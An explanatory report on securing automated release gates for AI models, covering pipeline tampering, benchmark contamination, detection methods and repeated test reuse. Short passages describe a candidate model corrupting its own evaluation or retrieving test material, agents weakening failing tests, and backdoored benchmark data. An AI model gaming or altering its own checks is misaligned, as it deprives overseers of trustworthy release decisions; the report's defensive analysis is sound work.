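# Securing the automated evaluations that decide which AI model versions are released

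## How an automated release gate works and how it can be corrupted

An evaluation gate is an automated step that tests a new version of an AI model and then blocks it or lets it move towards release, depending on the result. Developers use gates because models change often and testing every version by hand would take too long. Each version needs testing because a new round of training can make a model better at programming but worse at refusing dangerous requests, and a small edit to its standing instructions can have unintended effects. A program runs the tests, marks the answers and applies the rule for passing. The version under test is the candidate, the version in use is the current model, and moving the candidate to the next stage towards release is promotion.

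*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) places these gates between training and deployment, where they control which versions reach production. Readers can doubt a published benchmark score, ask for details or ignore it, but a gate's score triggers an action, perhaps without human review. Anyone who can change that score can therefore change what the public gets to use.

### From stored weights to promotion

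The design of an automated release gate comes from ordinary software engineering. Programmers on a team propose changes to code kept in a shared repository. Continuous integration is the practice of running automatic tests on every proposed change; a change that fails a test is not merged into the shared code. Most teams also automate packaging the program and installing it on servers, and engineers call the whole chain a CI/CD pipeline (CD stands for continuous delivery or deployment). *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes the pipeline as a series of stages that take source code through building, testing, packaging and deployment. AI developers have adopted this practice. Dropbox's rule, described in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*,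 is to treat each experiment on its Dash assistant like production code, which must pass tests before it is merged.

A candidate model enters the pipeline as stored weights, which are large files of numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted. Nobody can tell two such files apart by looking, so engineers identify each one by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file with a standard formula. The widely used formula SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody has published a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

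A hash doesn't show who computed it, so an intruder who swaps a file can also swap the hash listed beside it. Digital signatures address this with a pair of linked keys, one secret and one public. The signer uses the secret key and the file's hash to compute a code, the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that it was made from that hash and that secret key. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the secret key signed that exact file, but not that the signer was honest or authorized to use the key. Engineers can sign a statement about a test in the same way, and the signed statement is called an attestation.

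The next component is a set of test questions, each with a reference answer or marking instructions. The harness is the software that gives the model these tasks, collects its answers and computes the score. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) sets out the central loop in pseudocode. For each item in the question bank, the program sends the prompt to the candidate and records what happens. After the last item, it computes the metrics and checks each one against its threshold. The harness often doesn't handle the model's weights. In the evaluation service EvalHub, for example, the user supplies a model name and a network address, and the harness tests whatever model answers there, whether or not it matches the name (Red Hat, *Evaluate LLMs with EvalHub*).

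For arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, the harness can compare the answer directly with the reference. Open-ended answers need judgement, so many pipelines use a judge model, a second language model that grades the candidate's answers. The judge in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* accepts an answer only if it meets three criteria, one of which is that it meaningfully addresses the user's request.

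The gate then has to turn many results into one decision. EvalHub, as Red Hat explains, gives each benchmark a weight and takes the weighted average of the scores:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where sᵢ is the score on benchmark i and wᵢ its weight. The candidate passes overall if S reaches the threshold. Suppose a reasoning benchmark has weight 3 and a safety benchmark weight 1. A candidate that scores 90% on reasoning and 50% on safety gets (270 + 50) / 4 = 80%, and it clears an overall threshold of 80% with a dismal safety result. EvalHub therefore also accepts a separate threshold for each benchmark.

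Averages can also hide damage within a single benchmark. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, if a candidate fixes 40 that the current model got wrong and breaks 30 that it got right, accuracy still rises by one percentage point. *AgentDevel* (2026), which treats the improvement of AI agents as a series of software releases, compares the candidate with the current version question by question for this reason. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small research system that does not allow a candidate's accuracy to fall by more than 0.05 on any earlier release's held-out set (test questions kept out of training).

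The pass rule consists of thresholds and comparisons, and it is commonly kept in an editable settings file. In Red Hat's June 2026 guide, *Add automated AI evaluations to your CI/CD pipeline*, a proposed change to the model, prompts or settings starts the evaluation. If the candidate fails, the evaluation command returns the value 1, the pipeline stops, and the repository refuses the change. If it passes, the change can go ahead. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, promoting a new release means moving the default-model label to it from the old one, and the live server switches over without a restart.

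### A working example at GitHub

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes this kind of testing in a real product in unusual detail. The company's secret scanner looks for access tokens and keys that programmers may have left in their code. Many harmless strings look like keys, so the team built a system around a language model to filter out false alarms. The team wanted to improve precision, the share of alerts that concern a real secret, without losing too much recall, the share of real secrets that raise an alert. Hiding a real leaked key can do more harm than giving a developer one more alert, so a version could advance only if any drop in recall stayed within a range set in advance. Its speed, cost and reliability also had to be acceptable.

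The team reran the evaluation after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model, the way inputs were built or the surrounding logic. It recorded the prompt, model, dataset version and configuration for each run, and changed one major thing at a time so that it could trace an improvement to its cause. It was also wary of its own labels, because a developer may have closed an alert because it was false, but may equally have replaced the leaked key, accepted the risk or just wanted to get on with other work. GitHub recommends treating judge models' verdicts as further predictions, passing doubtful or high-impact cases to people, and sampling even the confident verdicts for systematic mistakes.

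False positives on the test dataset fell by 95%, and recall stayed within the limit. The team had studied this dataset's errors while tuning the system, and GitHub did not claim that the result predicted live performance. GitHub used the scores to support its decision to run a live experiment, and the account does not describe an automatic block.

These practices mostly protect against honest mistakes. A version log helps an engineer who has mixed up two runs, but it offers no protection against someone who writes a false entry or alters the dataset without changing its version number. GitHub was not trying to prevent such tampering, but anyone building a gate that decides releases automatically has to.

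### Who can corrupt the result

Chandramouli and colleagues use intent to distinguish attacks on a software pipeline from defects in it, and they count careless engineers among the people who can endanger it. Hurried developers are probably the most common source of corruption in an evaluation gate. Near a deadline, a developer can easily run the harness on last week's weights, include a folder of test questions in the training data, or rerun a failed test and keep the better result. The developer may not see any of this as cheating.

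A dishonest insider can do the same things deliberately and choose when to do them. Chandramouli and colleagues point out that insiders often use legitimate access, so controls that only keep outsiders out do little to stop them. An employee whose project depends on a release has a motive, and may well be one of the few people who know how the score is produced.

An intruder needs either the pipeline's credentials (the passwords and keys it uses to fetch code and publish results) or a way to edit the pipeline's code. *Defining Software Development Pipeline Code Attacks* (Gazzillo, 2026) explains why editing the code is enough. Even if the machine that runs the pipeline is well protected, it runs whatever is in the pipeline's code, with access to any source code, credentials and outputs the developers have given it, so someone who can edit that code doesn't need to break into the machine.

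Gazzillo traces several well-known attacks to this weakness. In the SolarWinds case, attackers changed the build system of a network product so that it inserted a back door, and the damage reached hundreds of government agencies and companies. The XZ Utils attackers disguised malicious code as test files for a compression library and altered the build so that it unpacked them. The Codecov case is the closest to an evaluation gate, because Codecov's tool measures how much of a program the tests cover, and customers' pipelines downloaded and ran it automatically during testing. Attackers modified the tool's script so that it sent them thousands of credentials. None of these attackers were trying to improve a test score, but the cases show how much an attacker can do with access to a pipeline. That such access would also let an attacker forge an evaluation is an inference, but a short one, because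 the pipeline also produces the score.

Suppliers are another possible source of corruption, because few developers write all their own benchmarks, harness code and training data, and many start from someone else's model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, lists code providers, model providers and the parties who train or own a model as possible adversaries, and considers what they can do if they collude. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) showed that a supplier of benchmark or training data can raise a model's score and plant hidden behaviour in it at the same time. The higher score then gives the developer a reason to accept the poisoned data.

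A candidate model can corrupt its own test, a problem with no real parallel in ordinary software. Many evaluations now let the model run programs, read files and sometimes search the web. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes exposure to test material during training, retrieval of it during the test, and leakage of it through the pipeline into the prompts. It treats retrieval as possible if the model had a means of looking things up, something in the prompt to search for, and an open route to the source. Meeting these conditions doesn't show that the model retrieved anything. A candidate with access to the scoring files can corrupt the test more directly. This can happen without anything like a motive, because training that rewards high scores can favour whatever behaviour produces them.

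AI agents that write pipeline code are the newest entry on the list. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the stock-market prospectus described in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). The prospectus does not define a contribution, so the figure may mix one-line edits with whole programs. It also lists automated evaluations and safety audits among the work in which Claude takes part. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August. At that volume, people cannot read every line closely. An agent told to fix a failing pipeline may do so by weakening the test, and a model may help build the gate that its successor has to pass. Agents can also come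 from outside. Gazzillo cites HackerBot-Claw, a malicious autonomous agent that stole credentials from many prominent code repositories, including Microsoft's.

### Five conditions for a trustworthy pass

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by working through the questions and the other with the answer key. Their marks are identical. To tell them apart, an examiner has to know how the exam was run, and the same goes for a model that has passed a gate. Whether the benchmark measures the right ability is a separate question. As a record of what happened, a pass deserves trust only if all of these conditions hold:

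1. The tested model is the one that ships. The weights that answered the questions must be the weights that users get, with the same instructions and settings around them. The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* checks this before it releases a candidate: the serving software has to report the candidate's hash, and its answers have to agree with the earlier ones on at least 75% of up to eight repeated tasks. This would catch many accidental mix-ups. Against a deliberate swap it is weaker, because tampered server software can report any hash, and a different model of similar ability might well agree on six tasks out of eight.

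2. The questions were unseen. They must have stayed out of the training data and away from the people and programs that tune the model. Real gates do not always meet this standard. *AgentDevel* makes its promotion decisions on the same questions that guide its improvements, and reserves a separate test set for a single evaluation at the very end.

3. The scorer was intact. The harness, the reference answers and the judge model must be the ones that the developer approved, and nothing may alter them while the test runs, the candidate included.

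4. The measurement was precise enough. A model's score varies with the choice of questions and often from one run to the next. The gate must ask enough questions, enough times, to tell a candidate above the pass mark from one just below it.

5. The rule was fixed beforehand. The developer must choose the thresholds, the weights and the number of permitted attempts before seeing the candidate's results. GitHub's limit on recall is a simple example.

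A small hypothetical gate helps to compare the ways in which these conditions fail. The gate has 1,000 equally weighted questions, and a candidate needs at least 850 correct answers (85%) to pass. The candidate's true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right given an endless supply of similar questions, is 83%, so it should fail. On a typical run without tampering, it gets about 830 answers right, which is short of the pass mark by 20 answers, or only 2% of the test.

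## Test questions that leak into training

The hypothetical gate blocks its candidate because the candidate falls about 20 correct answers short. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in the training data, can make up that shortfall without anyone changing the harness or the pass rule. Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 questions leaked and the candidate memorised the answers. It would get all 120 right and still score 83% on the other 880, or about 730, for a total of about 850, which is the pass mark. Because scores vary by chance, a little over half of such runs would pass.

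The number of leaked questions has to be much larger than the gain in correct answers because the candidate would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway. If p is its true accuracy and L is the number of leaked questions, the leak adds L(1 − p) correct answers on average. A gain of 20 at p = 0.83 therefore takes 20 / 0.17, or about 118 leaked questions.

### How the questions get in

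Language models first learn from enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Many benchmarks are on the web too, often with their answers. Crawlers can pick up the benchmark's own files, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that preserve the structure of a problem. The programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source projects, so the code was public before the benchmark existed. OpenAI stopped evaluating models on it after finding that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

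Test questions can also leak in during fine-tuning, the later training on smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the model Olmo 3. In the dataset for reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good answers, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score, which the Olmo team had reported, rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably explain the rise. The Olmo team had a decontamination procedure and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the error only because the team publishes its training data.

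Much fine-tuning data is now synthetic, meaning another model wrote it. If that model has memorised a benchmark, the exercises it writes may be lightly altered test questions, and a developer can contaminate a new model without ever downloading the benchmark. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) warns of this route but is weak evidence for how common it is. Developers also reword their existing data to get more of it, so Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training sets to hold more near-copies than Olmo's.

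An outside evaluator can leak test questions just by asking them. Companies usually let outsiders test a closed model only through an API, an interface that passes each prompt to the company's servers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the prompts arrive in plain text and could end up in a later training run despite a contract or a promise not to keep logs. The logs would normally lack the reference answers, but this offers little protection because the developer can have a stronger model write answers. Researchers often build contaminated training sets for experiments this way.

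The last route is through the developer's own files, and it may be the most important one for an internal gate. Test cases often come from the same customer conversations, documents and bug reports that a company uses for fine-tuning, and someone who gathers "all our support data" may include the test folder as well. tianpan.co's *When Your Test Set Leaks Into Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which a team builds an assistant that looks up answers in company documents, then trains a cheaper model on records of the assistant's work. If the test asks about the same documents, the answers end up in the training data even though nobody copied a test file. Some people add test items deliberately to raise a score, but leaks can happen by any of these routes without anyone intending them.

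### How much a leak raises the score

The most controlled evidence on tasks where a model must write out its answer comes from Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (adjustable weights). The benchmark was MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems in its test set. For each size, they trained separate models on versions of a web-text corpus that contained from zero to 3,162 copies of the whole test set.

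Up to 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. On both versions, every model they report fell back to 0.04% or less, regardless of its size or the number of copies. The models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics they could use on other problems. But models this small can solve almost no MATH problems without having seen them, so the experiment doesn't show how memory and real ability combine in a model that already scores 83%.

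A single copy did have an effect on a finer measure, the error in predicting the words of the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C) = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, C the computing power spent on training, and E the error that would remain however large C became. The constants C₀ and α describe how fast the error falls. For clean training data E was 3.594, and with 316 copies it was 0.0347. Almost every model that had seen even one copy did better than the clean limit of 3.594. On this measure one copy was worth more than unlimited computing power, at least if the curve holds far beyond the models they trained. A gate that counts correct answers would have noticed nothing at that dose.

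Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, disrupted memorised answers. An increase from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Models had the most trouble reciting long solutions, since one wrong word can disrupt the rest. Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect of contamination. The group also found that EleutherAI's popular LM Evaluation Harness accepted only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct, and they helped to repair it.

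The number of copies matters less than their share of the training data. *The Contamination Paradox*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, attributes memorisation to a model's size and to how much memorising the test can reduce its training error. For the largest model in the MATH experiment, 100 copies make up about 140 million of roughly 6.9 billion tokens (words or word fragments), or 2%. In a pretraining run of 30 trillion tokens, one copy would be about one part in 21 million. A stray copy on the web may therefore do little harm, even though large models memorise more easily. The same copy would make up a far larger share of a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples.

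Spiesberger and colleagues tested that level of contamination using 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They wrote four altered versions of each mystery in one half of the set, mixed these 500 items into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, and trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with models trained on clean data, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on the mysteries whose variants they had seen and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. The result for the Olmo model is the least reliable, because part of its lead came from the clean model getting worse. The researchers call this level of contamination natural, but that is debatable because they took it from MBPP, a benchmark of easy Python exercises, and applied it to all 125 mysteries at once.

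These findings are consistent with the MATH experiment. Tiny models that recited exact copies gained nothing on reworded problems, while larger models trained on varied versions learned something about how this benchmark works. The second pattern is a bigger problem for a release gate, because a developer that publishes half of its questions would normally trust scores on the private half, but training on variants of the published questions can raise scores on both.

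### Searching the training data

A developer running its own release gate has an advantage over outside critics because it can inspect its training data. The usual method is to list every run of n words in the test, called an n-gram, and flag training documents that contain any of them. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 in 2020. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models, used runs of 8, stored as hashes for speed. It scanned all the models' training data against 208 benchmarks, and in the worst dataset 0.026% of documents matched.

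Even at that low rate, a dataset of 10 million documents would contain 2,600 matches, more than enough to cover a test of 1,000 questions. The developers removed matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. Anyone who later builds a gate from one of the other 190 would be testing on questions whose matches were never removed from the training data. The developers also state that their search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

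Translation defeats word matching because a question and its translation may share no words. Schaeffer and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment by Yao and colleagues, who continued a model's training on foreign-language versions of English benchmarks and found that its scores on the English originals rose. Paraphrase is more common and evades word matching almost as well. A test question might ask for a function to "flatten a given nested list structure", while a training example gives a list that may contain other lists and asks for all the elements in order. An 8-word search would miss the match, even though a programmer would recognise the same exercise.

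To measure how much gets through, Spiesberger and colleagues first converted test questions and training texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then had a language model judge whether close pairs really posed the same task. This search covered all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data but only 1% of its pretraining data. It found equivalents for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. Finally, they ran the filters that AI developers have described in public over the pairs they had found:

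| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The figures partly reflect a broad definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, and any large collection of Python code will contain an exercise on flattening a list. Many of the MBPP duplicates are probably ordinary teaching material that nobody leaked. They may affect a score as much as leaked questions would, but a developer could hardly remove them all without removing much of basic programming from the training data.

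Some developers already search their training data for test questions by meaning. *IronLLM* (2026) uses word overlap for its pretraining data and an embedding search for its fine-tuning data, where it counts an example as a match only if it has the same meaning as the test item and asks for the same thing. Embedding search takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight high-end processors to embed about 260 gigabytes of text, and a full pretraining corpus is many times larger. It is also hard to choose a similarity cutoff. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8 (the maximum is 1), only 60% to 85% were true duplicates, so a loose cutoff discards useful data and a strict one misses many duplicates.

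A marker string, or canary, is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark creators put in their files to make leaked test questions much easier to find. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks with such a string in each one. A model developer can discard every document that contains the string, and an auditor can later check whether a model can complete the string.

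Both uses have gaps. The string protects only the copies that still carry it, and people who paste a question into a forum rarely include it. Developers also have to choose to filter on it, and Google instead looks for the text of benchmark questions. Several frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, have reproduced the BIG-bench string. That proves the string was in their training data, but the questions may not have been, because people also quote the string in articles about canaries. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the file without memorising that line.

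### Testing whether the model finds a question familiar

Without the training data, an investigator has to look for traces in the model. A common clue is perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises the model. For a text of t words it is

PPL = exp(−(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave to each word after reading the words before it. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10; if it gives every word 1/2, the perplexity is 2. Unusually low perplexity on a test item suggests that the model has seen it.

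Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to 31 open models in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, an early large survey using MATH and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They also gave each model the start of an item and checked whether it could produce the next few words exactly. To allow for text that is easy to predict, they had ChatGPT paraphrase the items and measured how much worse each model did on the paraphrases. About half the models looked suspicious. The small model Qwen-1.8B predicted every five-word run they tried in 223 GSM8K training items, 67 MATH training items and 25 MATH test items.

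Most of the survey's evidence concerns the benchmarks' training questions, which developers may legitimately use, though people often cite it as showing that half of all models had trained on the test. The survey's method compares a model's familiarity with the training questions and with the test questions. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that a model that has seen both sets can look just like one that has seen neither, and that no fixed cutoff suits models of different sizes.

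Other tests exploit the format of a question. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) shuffles the answer options to see whether a model assigns unusually high probability to the published order, which works only for multiple choice. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid one of the wrong options and some commercial models guessed it, which is hard to explain unless the models had been trained on the question. According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), the research lab Transluce found that Claude 3.5 "solved" broken security exercises by producing memorised answers. Such results are persuasive evidence of contamination, but a model that shows no such signs may still be contaminated.

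More recent work has made familiarity tests look much weaker. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on half the questions from six benchmarks and tested whether ten detectors could tell the two halves apart. On average, the best detector ranked a leaked question above an unseen one 89% of the time and several simpler ones did so about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Every detector got worse after the model had a short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions, and longer training weakened them further. The model still benefited from the leak, averaging 45.6% on the benchmarks against 40.5% for a model that went through both stages on clean data.

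When researchers contaminated a finished reasoning model as the last step, almost all the detectors did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on the half of the test questions it had not seen, so the two halves no longer looked different. Many current models go through reinforcement learning, so normal training would hide a leak for a developer that wanted to conceal one. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, found no detection method that works consistently across types of leak, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

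### Comparing old questions with new ones

Another approach looks for the inflated score itself instead of traces of contamination. *ConStat* (2024) defines contamination as a high score that doesn't carry over to equivalent questions. The tester rewrites each question and compares the model's results on both versions. A model with the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the original should do worse on the rewrite.

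Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested this comparison in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, using results that the ConStat researchers had released. The data included 74 models that those researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions. After a correction for difficulty, models trained on the actual test questions scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases. Two models trained only on legitimate training questions showed no such gap. The method detected 75% of the models trained on the leaked test.

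On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because the rewriting had made the items harder. Without a clean model to correct for this, the tester would have concluded that every model had trained on the test questions. The method also failed completely when the paraphrases themselves had leaked, since the model then did better on the rewritten version. Testing those models on newly written, unpublished questions did reveal the leak, with a gap of 33 points.

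Xiao and Cheng's main result is more reassuring, as ranking 47 public models by original or by paraphrased questions gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. These were fairly old open models, and the result applies to rankings, not to fixed pass marks. If every model gains two points from leaks, the ranking stays the same, but some models pass that should have failed. Comparing the candidate with the current model is safer if both were trained on the same leaked data, but this fails if the leak entered the training data between the two versions.

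The method is also not sensitive enough for the example gate. Paraphrasing all 1,000 questions would reduce the contaminated candidate's correct answers by about 20, a gap of two points. Xiao and Cheng could reliably detect only gaps of at least 3.4 to 5 points, depending on the benchmark. If the developer suspected a specific file of 120 questions, it could paraphrase just those and would see a gap of about 17 points. Without such a suspicion, it could easily miss a leak large enough to change the decision. *Spiking the training data to adjust for test set contamination* proposes planting some test examples in the training data at known rates, so that developers can measure how strongly their detectors respond and correct scores accordingly. The planted questions can then no longer fairly test the model, and the researchers have so far reported only simulations of the method.

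### Keeping the questions out

Since detection is weakest for small leaks, most of the protection has to come from prevention. The simplest measure is to limit access by storing the test files separately, denying the training programs permission to read them, and recording who reads them. This stops the training programs from accidentally collecting the test along with other files in an internal folder. It doesn't protect against copies made before the restriction, or against an employee who has read the test and later writes training examples that resemble it. Running the test can also expose it. If the harness calls the model through the company's normal service, the questions may be saved in the usage logs, and if an outside company runs the judge model, that company receives the reference answers as well as the questions.

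The developer should also filter test questions out of every dataset at every stage of training. A hash of the whole test file is almost useless for this, because adding one space changes it. Hashes of short runs of words still match after reformatting, and the team that cleans the training data can use them without seeing the readable test. But someone who guesses the first eight words of a question can recover the rest by trying every possible ninth word against the list of hashes, then every tenth, and so on. Computing the hashes with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Hashes don't match paraphrases or translations, so the developer should also search by meaning in fine-tuning data, where a small leak does the most damage.

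If a test question is known to have been written after the developer finished collecting training data, there is no need to search the data for it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* describes how GPT-4 solved ten out of ten CodeForces problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones, although OpenAI had reported no contamination. Ten problems is a small sample, and the newer ones could have been harder, but a drop from 100% to zero is difficult to explain without contamination.

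The guarantee depends on the true date of the last training data, including fine-tuning data, which may be months later than the cutoff a developer advertises. It doesn't cover a new question that closely follows an old one, or an answer that the model can look up during the test. It is also temporary, because the next web crawl will include last month's new questions. Questions written in a hurry also contain mistakes, and a replacement benchmark can have the same problem. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI encouraged people to use SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

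A private set, which its owner never publishes, is the strongest of these measures against web crawls. Insiders can still see the questions. If an outside evaluator owns the set, the developer can also see the prompts sent to its API, unless the evaluator hides them with special hardware. A private set is also less independent than it looks if its questions came from the same pool as a public benchmark, as the murder mysteries showed. Even if no question leaks, the developer learns a little about the set from each score and can use that to guide the next candidate.

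## Held-out tests that lose their value through repeated use

Each test result a developer announces reveals something about the test questions, even if the questions themselves stay secret. Suppose a team changes its training data and the new candidate fails a test of 1,000 questions, so the team undoes the change and tries another, which passes. The second change probably helps on other questions too, but part of the gain may come from quirks of this particular set, and the team can't tell how much. Adaptive reuse means testing repeatedly on one set while using earlier results to guide later candidates. Unlike contamination, it leaves no test questions in the training data for anyone to find.

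### Picking the luckiest candidate

Repeated testing makes it more likely that a candidate that should fail will pass, even if the developers learn nothing from the results. The candidate in the example gate has a true accuracy of 83% and needs 850 correct answers out of 1,000. Its score varies with which questions are in the test, with a standard deviation (a typical swing) of about 12 answers, so it has roughly a 5% chance of passing. If the developer trains and tests 32 such candidates, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%, although all 32 should fail. The best of them gets about 855 answers right on average.

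Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain. On a fresh test set it is

overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores and h² is the share of their variance (σ²) that comes from real differences in quality. The factor κ is how far the highest of several random draws usually lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 32 draws it is about 2.07. If the candidates are equally good, h² is zero and the winner's score is too high by 1.2 × 2.07, or about 2.5 percentage points. If half the variance is real, half of the winner's lead over the average is luck.

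The best-documented case of such selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions there privately and publish only the best score. It identified 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta that were tested between January and March 2025, as Meta prepared to release Llama 4.

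To see what a company could gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the gap was ordinary noise, but a company with 27 entries can choose the one whose score noise raised the most. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are harder to rely on because its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text reports about 50 points from 20.

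Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper. In November 2024, Cohere asked the operators why its model appeared in so few comparisons. The next month, the operators published a policy in which they promised consistent sampling, and Singh and colleagues believe their questions helped prompt it. They recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and cap the number of variants a company can test at once, perhaps at three. Fresh questions don't cure this problem, because the Arena has it even though visitors keep writing new prompts. A company's internal release gate has the same problem, and outsiders can't see how many candidates failed before one passed.

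### Learning from passes and failures

Results can also steer the search towards the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack on machine-learning competitions whose questions have yes-or-no answers:

1. Submit many answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept sheets give.

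A random sheet that scores above 50% matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With k sheets and n questions, the final sheet beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), even though the attacker knows nothing about the subject. In a simulation with 4,000 questions on the leaderboard and 8,000 held back, the final sheet did well on the leaderboard questions but no better than guessing on the held-back ones.

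The attacker only needs to know whether each submission scored above or below half, so hiding the exact scores does not stop the attack. Nobody would build a language model this way, but a team that keeps every change that passed and drops every change that failed is doing something similar, though much weaker.

### Calculating how many questions a gate needs

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built an early integration system that accounts for this leak. Its users write the pass rule as a condition on three quantities: n, the new model's accuracy; o, the old model's accuracy; and d, the share of questions on which their answers differ. For example,

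n − o > 0.02 +/- 0.01

requires a gain of more than two percentage points and sets an error tolerance of one point. The user also chooses a reliability, such as 0.9999, which is the probability that the system makes no error larger than the tolerance during the whole life of the test set. If the measured gain is 2.5 points, the true gain could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5, and the system can't tell whether the condition holds. The user decides in advance whether such cases fail, which keeps out more bad models, or pass, which blocks fewer good ones.

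The last settings limit reuse of the test set. The user states how many tests the set must support and who will see the results. Developers may see every pass or fail, see results only until a version passes and the set is retired, or see nothing because the results go to an address they can't read. When the set reaches its limit, the system raises an alarm that a new one is needed, and developers can then use the old questions for everyday work.

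The required number of questions follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. Take one candidate, chosen without any knowledge of the test, and N questions drawn at random. Then

P(measured accuracy − true accuracy > ε) ≤ exp(−2Nε²)

where ε is the tolerance. Let δ be the acceptable probability of error, which is one minus the reliability. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) questions.

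Suppose the developer instead fixes H candidates before testing any of them. The chance that at least one score is too high is at most the sum of the separate chances, H · exp(−2Nε²), so the gate needs

N = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

With adaptive reuse, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly, because each new candidate depends on the test questions through the earlier results. But those results are only a string of passes and failures. Imagine writing down in advance which candidate the team would submit after every possible string. There is one first candidate, two possible second candidates, four possible third ones and so on, which makes just under 2^H in total. This list doesn't depend on the questions, so the argument for fixed candidates works again with 2^H in place of H:

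N = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

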